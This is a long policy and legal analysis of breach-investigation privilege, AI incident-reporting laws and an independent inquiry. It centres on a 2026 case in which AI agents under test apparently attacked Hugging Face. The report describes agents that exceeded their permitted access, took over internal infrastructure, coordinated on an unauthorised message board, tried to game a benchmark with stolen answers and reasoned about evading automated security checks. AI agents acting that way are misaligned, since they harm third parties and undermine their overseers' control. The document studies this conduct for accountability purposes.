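Under the Australian cases, a lab that promises to publish an independent review may have difficulty claiming privilege over it, because the promise is evidence that the review isn't mainly for the lawyers. A lab that wants the benefits of publication should probably accept that it can't also claim privilege over the report.

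### What lawyers did next

For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods studied how these rules affect investigations by conducting 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes. They did not record the interviews, because early discussions suggested that recording would make people uncomfortable or lead them to withdraw. Instead, at least two researchers attended each interview and one took notes. They later sent a summary of the findings to all participants, who suggested only minor changes.

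By then lawyers already played a large part in incident response. The study cites the security company CrowdStrike as reporting that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020. After the Capital One ruling, many lawyers adopted stricter versions of habits they already had:

- They hired a forensic firm that had never worked for the client, or at least drew up a new contract that gave the investigation a legal purpose.
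- They had the client pay from its legal budget, or paid the firm themselves and billed the client.
- They shared findings only with a small group of decision-makers. Technical staff would join a call, answer a question and then have to leave.
- They asked investigators to leave recommendations out of the report.
- They often told investigators not to write a final report.

None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged a written report, and about half routinely told the forensic firm not to produce one. One lawyer said that the share of his cases ending with a written report fell from about 75% before the Capital One ruling to at most 25% after it. An investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report less than 5% of the time, because it would have to list "all the screw ups".

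If no one writes a report, there is none to hand over and no dispute over whether it is privileged. Some lawyers instead preferred a short set of slides or a memo in their own words, which they thought a court was more likely to protect. Investigators complained that lawyers sometimes garbled the technical advice when passing it on.

The study found much less support for running two investigations. Squire Patton Boggs' *3 Ways to Shield Cyber Reports After Clark Hill Breach Ruling* (2021) advised companies to consider this, but no interviewee endorsed it as a way to protect a report, and several considered it too expensive. One lawyer thought people had misread the Target ruling, because Target needed a separate investigation for the card companies anyway. Two investigations usually happen because two organisations have been affected, as in July 2026, when OpenAI and Hugging Face each had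 to investigate its own systems.

OpenAI described CrowdStrike as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel", which is the kind of wording lawyers use to support a claim of privilege. This may help explain why the public received OpenAI's own account and nothing signed by CrowdStrike, but it doesn't show that OpenAI restricted what CrowdStrike could write.

### The cost to learning

Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that these habits make it harder for companies to learn from breaches. Some of the harm comes during the investigation. If an examiner has to send every request through a lawyer, evidence may disappear before the answer arrives. At an AI lab, engineers may be the only people who can explain an odd pattern in an agent's transcript, so keeping them off calls could lead investigators to the wrong explanation.

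Findings are harder to use without a written report. One investigator said he couldn't read 7,000 network addresses aloud to a client who needed to block them. Employees who heard the spoken briefing may leave, and nobody can check a year later whether the company made the recommended repairs. The security team also has no outside recommendation to cite when asking managers for money. Insurers rarely receive written findings either, so they learn little about which precautions work.

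The reports that do get written are also unrepresentative. Several lawyers were more willing to commission a report when the client's defences had been good than when they had been very poor, so anyone who later studies these reports will see too few of the worst failures.

The study provides good evidence that these practices exist and a plausible account of the damage, but its interviews can't measure how common the practices are across all breaches, as the researchers acknowledge. They also had no measurements of security before and after the Capital One ruling. Forensic investigators have an interest in writing reports and recommending further work, so their complaints should be discounted somewhat, although some of the lawyers shared them. The study also drew heavily on law firms that handle many small breaches for insurers. These firms were the most reluctant to commission reports.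 A frontier lab would probably hire a larger firm, whose lawyers tended to decide case by case whether to commission one.

### In defence of privilege

Lawyers who defend privilege argue that people speak more frankly when they don't expect to see their words in a lawsuit. An engineer who suspects that her change to a firewall let the intruder in may tell a lawyer at once but hesitate to write it in a message that plaintiffs could read. Privilege can therefore help the lab learn of the change sooner, although it can't hide the change itself.

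Early guesses are also often wrong. In one case in the study, a chief executive decided that intruders had entered through the IT director's computer, but timestamps later showed that the breach had begun before they compromised that computer. A plaintiff could quote such a guess long after the investigators had abandoned it. In another case, a preliminary report accused the company of "a pervasive culture of non-compliance", a much broader claim than logs can support.

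Recommendations create a similar risk. Suppose investigators recommend nine improvements, the lab makes the three it considers most useful, and an intruder later exploits a weakness that one of the other six was meant to fix. The lab's choice may have been reasonable with a limited budget, but the list will make it look negligent. If only companies that investigate thoroughly produce such lists, they will fare worse in lawsuits than companies that don't investigate.

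The distinction between legal and business purposes is also somewhat artificial. *Privilege Lessons From Clark Hill Cybersecurity Doc Ruling* (Meal, Visser and Cohen, 2021) points out that there are compelling legal reasons to investigate and contain a breach. A lab can't tell which laws require it to notify someone until it knows what the intruder took, and its lawyers need the same facts as the security team to advise it.

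These are good reasons to protect legal advice and tentative discussions, but weaker reasons to have no final report, since a company can limit the report to findings the evidence supports. The fear of lawsuits also seems larger than the risk. Schwarcz and colleagues cite research showing that most breaches never lead to a lawsuit, and that only a fairly small share of the lawsuits reach discovery. A theft of weights might be different. It may not expose customer data, but investors could sue over the lost value, and people harmed by a stolen copy could claim that the lab was careless in protecting the weights.

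### Sharing the report with an agency

A company that gives a protected document to an outsider may lose the protection. Lawyers call this waiver. Disclosure to almost any outsider can end attorney-client privilege, but work-product protection usually survives unless the document goes to an adversary. Courts disagree about whether to allow selective waiver, which lets a company show a report to police or a regulator and still withhold it from plaintiffs.

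Suppose a lab gives the FBI a privileged report on a suspected theft of weights. The FBI might connect the intruder with other cases, but a plaintiff could argue that the lab gave up its right to keep the report confidential by sharing it. Lawyers often avoid this problem by briefing agencies orally, and several in the study said the FBI was comfortable with this. One said the Federal Trade Commission often asked for anything the company had shared with other agencies, which made him more cautious about sharing at all.

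Giving an agency logs, file hashes and network addresses should carry little legal risk for a lab, because privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts. It is harder to decide whether to share the analysis, including any criticism of the lab's own staff.

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to make it safer for companies to share information about cyberattacks. It protects them from some liability for sharing defensive measures and technical signs of an attack, which the Act calls "cyber threat indicators". Sharing these with the federal government through a process run by the Department of Homeland Security also doesn't waive privilege. The company must meet several conditions, such as removing personal information. A 2022 law has a similar rule for the reports it requires from operators of critical infrastructure.

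The 2015 Act would help a lab that wanted to pass on the addresses a thief had used. It wouldn't clearly cover a full report explaining why managers had postponed a repair, and it doesn't stop plaintiffs from obtaining the same facts from the lab. The Act lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November and has since extended it for short periods, one of which ran until 30 September 2026, so a lab's lawyers would have to confirm that it is in force before relying on it.

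### Protecting the report while disclosing the facts

Some legal commentators have proposed a new privilege for cybersecurity work that wouldn't depend on hiring a lawyer. Schwarcz and colleagues think these earlier proposals go too far, because they would also shield the results of security tests done before a breach. Their interviews suggested that companies run these tests even without much protection, and plaintiffs and regulators need the results to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

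They propose a narrower privilege that would apply after a breach, whoever investigated it. It would cover messages among the company's own technical staff as well as the forensic firm's report, and the company could share this material with insurers, regulators or business partners without losing the protection. They also suggest barring plaintiffs from using repairs made after a breach as evidence of earlier carelessness. US courts already have such a rule for physical safety, so a shop can fix a broken stair without appearing to admit fault.

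In return, companies would have to disclose more facts. A modest version would extend existing reporting duties to all severe incidents, but the company would still select the facts, and evidence it never collected would be lost. A more ambitious version would require companies or independent providers to preserve logs, disk images and other evidence through a separate process, and to give it to plaintiffs during discovery. Automated tools might also produce standard reports.

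Combining the privilege with a duty to disclose is attractive because it would let investigators write freely while still giving plaintiffs and regulators information. But both parts would have to become law. The privilege alone would let companies withhold more than they can under the present rules, and they have an obvious reason to lobby for it without the duty.

For AI labs, the law would also have to define when a breach begins. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after staff discovered the Artifactory takeover. Messages about that decision might count as incident response, which the new privilege would cover, or as ordinary management, which it wouldn't. They could be among the most important evidence of whether OpenAI acted carefully. The law should exclude messages about whether to continue a dangerous activity from the privilege.

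The evidence-preservation rule would need adapting too. A tool that copies office computers won't capture agents' transcripts or the temporary machines in a training cluster. The preserved evidence could also reveal a model's design or the lab's remaining weaknesses, so a court might have to appoint a neutral examiner instead of giving everything to the plaintiffs. For some public investigation boards, the law instead limits the use of their reports in lawsuits.

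### One report or two

Suppose a lab finds that a contractor's account has read every file of a 1 TB model, and the lab can't explain 600 GB of outgoing traffic. That traffic could contain a compressed copy of the model, though not a full one. The lab has to decide whether to commission one forensic report or two.

A lab could have a forensic firm work for its security team and board and write one open report with findings and recommended repairs. The lab can share this report with its cloud provider and the authorities, but must expect plaintiffs to get it. The lab could instead have its lawyers commission a single confidential report, with few readers and no recommendations. A court might still refuse to protect that report, since any lab would need to find out whether its weights had been stolen, even if it expected no lawsuit.

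A lab can commission two investigations, with one firm producing an open report and another helping the lawyers assess possible claims. Both firms can work from identical copies of the logs and disk images, but the lab pays twice, its engineers answer many of the same questions twice, and more outsiders learn how it protects its weights. The firms may also disagree, such as over whether a compressed copy of the weights left the lab. A plaintiff who gets only the open report would still see that firm's account of what happened.

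Some invented figures show how the costs compare. Suppose one investigation costs $800,000, a second adds $700,000, and there is a 20% chance of a lawsuit that reaches discovery. Keeping the damaging analysis from the plaintiffs would save the lab $5 million. The chance that a court would protect the lawyers' report is 70% with two investigations and 40% with one. Finally, suppose confidentiality around a single report keeps the security team from making a repair. This raises the chance of another theft, which would cost $200 million, by one percentage point.

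| Choice | Forensic fees | Expected saving in court | Expected cost of the missed repair | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One open report | $0.8 million | None | None | $0.8 million |
| One confidential report | $0.8 million | $0.4 million (20% × 40% × $5 million) | $2 million (1% × $200 million) | $2.4 million |
| Two reports | $1.5 million | $0.7 million (20% × 70% × $5 million) | None | $0.8 million |

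With these figures, two reports cost the same as one open report, before counting the engineers' time and the added security risk. If the lab could save $50 million in court, the second investigation would be well worth the cost. The confidential report is the worst choice because even a small increase in the chance of another theft outweighs the legal saving. The confidential report would be a better option if a missed repair were unlikely or another theft would do little harm.

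A lab can get much of the benefit of two reports for less money by commissioning one open report and having its lawyers write a confidential memo about what the findings mean for possible lawsuits. In a case about the health insurer Premera, the judge said that a document an attorney drafted this way to prepare for litigation would be protected, even though the underlying audits were not. The lab could still hire another forensic firm if the lawyers later had a narrow technical question that arose only from a claim, such as whether a particular attack had used the stolen copy.

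## Whom the lab must tell, and when

The law may require a lab to tell somebody about a breach before any report the lab commissions is finished. No single law covers breaches at AI labs. A lab may have to notify a state emergency agency, a European regulator, its investors and the people whose data the intruder saw, and each duty has its own trigger and deadline. The table shows these duties as of mid-November 2026.

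| Recipient and law | Trigger | Deadline | Required content | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services (SB 53) | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether the lab was using the model internally | In force |
| A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services (RAISE Act) | Same definition | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | Same as California | From 1 January 2027 |
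| Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general (SB 315) | Same definition | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | Almost the same as California | Signed; reporting probably from 1 January 2027 |
| European AI Office (AI Act and code of practice) | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days, and 5 for exfiltrated weights | Events, harm, response, root cause | In force; the code covers signatories only |
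| Investors (Form 8-K, Item 1.05) | Material cybersecurity incident | 4 business days after the company decides it is material | Nature, scope, timing, likely impact | In force for listed companies |
| US cybersecurity agency CISA (CIRCIA) | Substantial cyber incident; ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours | Detailed technical report, with later supplements | Final rule under White House review |
| European data protection authority (GDPR) | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | Kind and amount of data, likely consequences, response | In force |
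| Affected people (GDPR; US state laws) | High risk to them (GDPR); exposure of listed kinds of data (states) | Without undue delay (GDPR); 30 days in California | Plain description and advice | In force |

The reporting deadlines start from different events. Suppose a listed lab with European customers gets an alert on Monday 3 May 2027 about 600 GB of unexplained traffic. On Thursday its investigators conclude that someone has probably taken a copy of the weights, along with some European users' chat records. The following Monday, 10 May, management decides that the incident is material. The lab must notify the data protection authority by 9 May, and CISA by the same day if the federal rule is in force and covers the lab. If it signed the European code, it must send the AI Office a first report by 11 May. It must tell investors by 14 May. If nobody has been hurt, the lab does not have to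 report the incident under the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

### Three state laws with one definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) supplied the definition that the other two states adopted. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or exfiltrates them, and death or bodily injury results
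- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

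The first item contains the main gap in these laws. A lab that knows a foreign state has copied its best model doesn't have to report the theft until somebody is injured as a result. By then the report is of little use for finding the thief. If a stolen copy helps someone build a weapon two years later, the lab would first have to learn that its model was involved, and the access logs from the time of the theft may no longer exist. If a state uses the copy quietly for research or espionage, the lab may never have to report the theft.

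The 24-hour rule doesn't close the gap. It applies only to a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so the event must already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. Read literally, the rule leaves out a theft that threatens lives but hasn't yet killed anyone. If a model copied out its own weights, a lab might argue that this falls into the second category, because California counts intangible property and the law's list of catastrophic behaviour includes evading the developer's control. But the loss would have to exceed $1 billion, and the argument wouldn't cover an ordinary theft by people.

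Earlier texts in both states were broader. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes a previous version of the law, under which unauthorised access to the weights was one of the events that could make an incident reportable. New York then amended the law, bringing its definitions closer to California's. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would also have required labs to report, within 72 hours, the theft or escape of weights that increased the risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

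The three laws differ in timing. California's 15 days run from discovery. In New York, under the text published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, which means a lab can't postpone the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion. Carahsoft, a technology reseller, says incident reporting in Illinois begins on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) can be read as putting all the core duties a year later, so a lab should check the statute itself.

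It is also uncertain which labs the laws cover. They apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and labs rarely publish how many they use. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to qualify. More labs have probably passed that threshold since.

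Even when a lab must report an incident, the report can be brief. It must include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the lab was using the model internally. The lab may amend the report when it learns more, but it doesn't have to. New York exempts the reports from its public records law, and its first annual summary, with the incidents anonymised, is due in 2028. New York's new office can make rules that require more information, including information gathered after an incident, so it could require the results of an investigation. A large developer that fails to report there faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

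### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

Since nobody was hurt in the July 2026 attack, only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyze that category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, and conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

It is unclear whether the agents meant to deceive the tester. They bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which looks like deception, but they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. In August, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had written messages in Artifactory folder names. This strengthens the case for deception somewhat, although agents may use an odd channel only because no other is open to them.

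The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it. Arnold and Llerena think this condition is arguably met. The benchmark, ExploitGym, measured hacking skill on set tasks in a controlled environment, and as far as they know, nobody designed it to provoke an attack on a real company.

The hardest condition to meet is that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that autonomous hacking ability raises the possible damage, but so do most improvements in AI models. The losses in July were limited and far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion. One could reasonably reply that the law's list of catastrophic behaviour includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evading the developer's control, and the agents did both. But the law requires a risk of mass harm from such behaviour, and a theft of test answers is weak evidence of that risk.

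The duty is easy to escape because all three conditions must be met. If a lab's lawyers gave the conditions independent chances of 60%, 80% and 30%, they would put the chance of a duty to report at about 14%. California also said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that Newsom should have kept the original.

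Arnold and Llerena's deeper objection is that these laws don't require a lab to report anything until it has the information that mandatory reporting is supposed to bring to light. A lab often can't tell whether a model deceived it, or how much the risk has grown, until someone has investigated.

### What the Institute for Law & AI would change

Arnold and Llerena would require labs to report model theft and loss of control even if nobody is harmed. More generally, they would require labs to report events that would change the government's or the public's view of the risks: those that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or expose a security failure. They also want the laws to cover more than released products. Labs will often run their most capable models internally first, with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI did in July.

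Arnold and Llerena would also require more detail, including how the lab detected the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before, how quickly it told the victims and what it would change before restarting the model. OpenAI voluntarily answered several of these questions in August, five weeks later, including the awkward one about earlier incidents. But a lab that volunteers such facts draws more criticism than one that keeps quiet. They would therefore give agencies the power to make rules about what labs must report and to obtain missing information.

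Companies usually object that broad duties would overwhelm the authorities with trivial reports. Arnold and Llerena propose making the reports easy to file. For most events, a lab could send a simple notice and then a fuller account once the incident is over, and it could combine minor events in periodic, anonymised reports. This seems right for stolen weights in particular, because confirmed thefts are rare enough that an agency could read every notice, and the harm from missing one is large. Unexpected behaviour by a model is a much vaguer category, and labs run so many tests that a badly worded rule could produce thousands of reports.

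Finally, the information has to reach someone who can use it. A state emergency office can't do much about a foreign intelligence service, and some state laws limit what agencies may share from labs' assessments of their internal models. Arnold and Llerena want such reports sent to federal agencies and selected information shared with close allies.

These ideas have some support. In August, OpenAI itself called for California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, says that California will need to make sure enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. In Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to report incidents to the federal government, and one of its sponsors, Nathaniel Moran, had already introduced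 a separate bill on reporting (Politico, 2026, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*).

### Europe's five-day deadline

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay. The code of practice sets deadlines for a signatory's first report: 2 days if its model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

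The five-day category expressly includes the exfiltration of weights, whether by a thief or by the model itself, and doesn't require an injury. A lab that signed the code would therefore have to tell EU regulators about a theft that it could legally keep from California regulators. This duty may not be firm, because the Act defines a serious incident by its harmful results, and a lab could argue that a theft with no visible effects hasn't caused any harm yet, although a signatory that argued this would be breaking its own commitment.

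The code also requires much more than the state laws do. The lab must describe the chain of events, the harm, its response and a root cause analysis, as far as it knows them. It must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. So a signatory can't end its investigation with only a spoken briefing, which many American lawyers prefer.

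OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these deadlines, and Meta refused to sign. Meta is still subject to the Act, but not to the five-day limit. If the Hugging Face attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI's first report would have been due around 25 July 2026, five days after it linked its agents to the attack. The reports are confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI sent one. The European Commission can also open its own inquiry.

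### What changes when a lab is listed

A company listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a material cybersecurity incident in a public filing, under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must decide whether an incident is material without unreasonable delay after discovering it, and must file within four business days of deciding that it is. It must state what it knows of the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact, and amend the filing when missing facts emerge. It may leave out technical details if publishing them would hamper its response. If the US attorney general finds that disclosure would seriously threaten national security or public safety, the company can delay filing, initially for up to 30 days.

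Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, are listed, so the rule already applies to them. OpenAI and Anthropic started as private companies, and the press has reported preparations for a listing at both. xAI belongs to SpaceX, so whether the rule covers it depends on whether SpaceX is listed.

The theft of a model may not be material to a very large company. Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million to train, less than 0.1% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of about $350 billion. Alphabet would also have to consider its reputation and competitive position, but it could make a serious argument that it need not disclose the theft. OpenAI and Anthropic would find that argument much harder to make if they were publicly listed, because most of their value depends on a few models.

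Listing would also have changed how OpenAI handled its 2023 intrusion. Executives decided not to disclose it because the hacker had taken no customer or partner information. Investors care about trade secrets too, so a listed company would have had to assess the value of the stolen design information and be ready to defend that assessment. Even before its shares start trading, a company can mislead investors if its prospectus describes a breach as something that might happen when the company knows one already has.

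### Critical infrastructure and personal data

The US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but left the details to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA sent its final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The rule was still there on 11 November, and its final provisions and effective date remain unknown, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

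If the rule resembles the 2024 proposal, it may do more about stolen weights than the three AI laws do. The proposal covers any company in 16 sectors, including information technology, that is too large to count as a small business. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) explain in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* that a substantial loss of confidentiality is enough to trigger a report, even if the affected systems aren't themselves critical infrastructure. The theft of a frontier model would very probably qualify. But in June companies pressed CISA to narrow its definitions of covered companies and reportable incidents, and CISA made no commitment either way.

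Another federal agency might learn of a theft before CISA does. Defence contractors with security clearances must report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*. CIRCIA would let a company skip the report to CISA if it has already given another federal agency substantially similar information on a similar timetable and the two agencies have agreed to share it. But the proposal didn't name any existing reporting duty that qualifies.

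Personal-data laws are older and set stricter deadlines, but they protect people's information rather than a company's secrets. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a lab has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority and can supply details in stages. When it handles data for a business customer, it must tell that customer without undue delay, and the customer deals with the authority. A theft of weights alone usually falls outside these laws. Europe may be an exception, because data protection authorities there consider that some models contain personal data, since users can extract details about real people from them.

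These laws also assume that the organisation whose data leaked knows about the leak. When a lab's agents break into somebody else's database, the duty to notify falls mainly on the database's owner, who may not have noticed the break-in. Neither of the victims that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed it.

### The Australian Medicare case

When notice depends largely on the lab's goodwill, a government may not learn of a breach for months, as happened in the Medicare case. On 18 June 2026 OpenAI's agents gained access to a system connected with Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September. The case came up at a hearing in October.

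Eighty-four days passed between the access and the notice. OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to discover what had happened, depending on which day in August it made the discovery, and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the second period, which was the shorter one, so better monitoring could have saved more time than any deadline. Under a 72-hour rule, the government would have heard in August or the first days of September. A 15-day rule would have made no difference if OpenAI made the discovery on or after 26 August.

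The second delay still matters, because the victim could lose evidence as its old logs were deleted. An organisation that keeps logs for 60 days would have deleted those of 18 June by 17 August, perhaps before OpenAI knew anything. One that keeps them for 90 days would have had them until 16 September, six days after the notice. If OpenAI found out early in August, most of the time the Australians had to secure their own records passed before they were told.

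None of the American AI laws would have forced OpenAI to act sooner unless someone was injured or the model's deception met the fourth category. Australia's privacy law gives an organisation 30 days to assess a suspected breach, but the duty falls on whoever holds the data. OpenAI may have had good reasons to wait. It was reviewing very many agent records and had dozens of third parties to notify, and sending a government a false alarm would also have done some damage.

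The notice was slower than in the Hugging Face attack. In July OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but Hugging Face had already announced the breach, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long. Voluntary notification seems to work best when the victim already knows something is wrong and so needs the notice least. Two cases can't prove this, but they are a good argument for a fixed deadline whenever a lab learns that its model has entered someone else's system. The lab should notify the victim first, since only the victim can save its own logs.

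### Early notice and its costs

An early announcement may alert the intruder, who may then hurry to copy what is left. This risk is a strong reason to delay a public statement for a few days while the security team closes every point of access. The lab can still tell an agency in confidence with little risk, as long as it avoids any system the intruder may be reading. The risk is also a weak reason for delay once a breach is over, as in the Medicare case.

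Early accounts are often wrong, and a wrong account can send other companies looking for the wrong traces. Several of the laws allow for this. CISA has told companies worried about its 72-hour deadline that they can report what little they know and supplement it later. California's ban on developers making misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. If a lab doesn't yet know whether its weights were taken, saying so is more useful than issuing a confident denial that it later has to withdraw.

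Public disclosures lead to lawsuits more often than confidential reports do. An 8-K filing can lower the share price and bring claims from investors within days. New York keeps incident reports out of its public records. Fein and colleagues explain that CIRCIA preserves privilege, exempts reports from freedom-of-information requests and bars regulators from basing enforcement on their contents. A lab that tells no agency about a theft because it fears lawsuits is therefore avoiding a fairly small risk. Its silence may also make a later lawsuit worse, since plaintiffs will ask who knew about the theft and for how long.

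Reporting also creates a security risk. Some participants at CISA's meetings worried that if one agency collected details of many companies' systems and unrepaired weaknesses, a single intrusion there would expose them all. A first notice about stolen weights doesn't need such details. An agency could start warning others if it knew only the name of the model, the dates, whether the copy was complete, and the intruder's network addresses.

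### What deadlines do to the investigation

A 72-hour reporting deadline means that the lab's own staff will usually carry out the first investigation, perhaps with a firm already on retainer. An outsider can still examine the causes later, but by then the lab will have given the authorities its own account and will have some interest in defending it.

Deadlines also bring in lawyers, since someone has to decide whether the facts meet a legal definition. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* advises companies to involve legal counsel in assessing an event "as part of a privileged internal investigation". This helps companies meet deadlines, but it also extends confidentiality to the earliest discussions, in which engineers say most freely what they think went wrong.

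The choice of trigger affects what staff are willing to write. If the deadline runs from the lab's determination, a message such as "the weights are probably gone" may count as one, so staff learn to write "anomalous traffic under review" and managers put off the meeting where they would have to decide. New York's reasonable-belief test and the stock-market rule against unreasonable delay both limit this, but neither removes the incentive. A better trigger for stolen weights would be an event the lab can't reinterpret, such as an unauthorised account reading a complete copy, or unexplained outgoing traffic large enough to contain one.

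What a report must contain matters at least as much as when it is due. A lab can satisfy the three state laws with a few sentences and no follow-up. The European code requires a root cause and a final report, so someone has to keep investigating after service is restored and write up the findings. The CIRCIA proposal would make companies preserve records of an incident for two years, which would help a later investigator even if the first report had little detail. For a suspected theft of weights, the most useful combination would be a short confidential notice within about three days, an immediate duty to preserve the logs, and a full written account some weeks later, when the lab has had time to find out what happened.

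## Outside researchers admitted by the lab

A lab's written account is easier to believe if someone with no stake in the lab has examined the evidence. Independent reviewers can do this, but they can't compel anyone to cooperate, so the lab that admits them largely decides what they examine. The most detailed example so far is an inquiry into how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July 2026.

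### Six days at OpenAI

Three researchers carried out the inquiry: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work that evening. On 26 August, the day OpenAI published its own technical report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out their terms and findings. The main terms were these:

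- They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. The original plan was a single visit of two days.
- They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.
- OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July.
- OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and the contents of an unauthorised message board where the agents had left each other more than 70,000 messages and files.
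- They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- They couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, except a general description of the scope and terms.

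The agreement listed seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already published for incidents of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

| Question | Answer in brief |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | An unreleased research model (about 95% of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running without its usual hacking filters |
| What were their instructions? | To solve hacking tasks using one specified weakness each |
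| What happened, in what order? | The agents set up the main message board on 8 July, and hundreds of them turned to Hugging Face on 11 July |
| How did the agents reason? | Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway |
| Did they conceal their actions? | They often tried to get past automated checks, but rarely reasoned about hiding from people |
| Did they collaborate? | About 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack |
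| Did the test itself contribute? | Yes, because many tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat |

The inquiry changed the public explanation of the attack. According to early accounts, the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored, because they believed a checker would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such checker. Their conclusion about motives relies on an automated classification of 100 agents, which the researchers had no time to inspect carefully, and the two motives were often hard to separate.

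The agents frequently reasoned about evading automated security checks at OpenAI as well as at Hugging Face. This evidence from the inquiry probably makes the deception condition in California's reporting law easier to meet than it seemed in July, but the condition about catastrophic risk remains just as hard to meet.

### What OpenAI kept out of scope

The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. It also did not cover the agents' use of message boards during training since May, their intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July, or whether they had used the same board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.

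These exclusions removed most questions about people. The chosen period included OpenAI's decision to restart its hacking tests after the Artifactory takeover. The researchers could record that decision, but their task did not include assessing it.

OpenAI justified its dates by saying that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The transcripts and Hugging Face's account support the end date, but checking the start date was outside the agreed scope. The start date excluded the access to the Australian Medicare system on 18 June, which OpenAI discovered only in August. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other websites,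 incidents that OpenAI had chosen not to disclose. These cases may have had different causes, but they suggest that a search for similar incidents would have been worthwhile.

### How the evidence grew

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the researchers an incomplete copy of the message board and about 80 transcripts it had selected. It later added about 200 transcripts, and handed over the full board late on the last day. The researchers wrote a draft but warned that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they proposed a wider set of data, and offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that assembling everything would take much longer.

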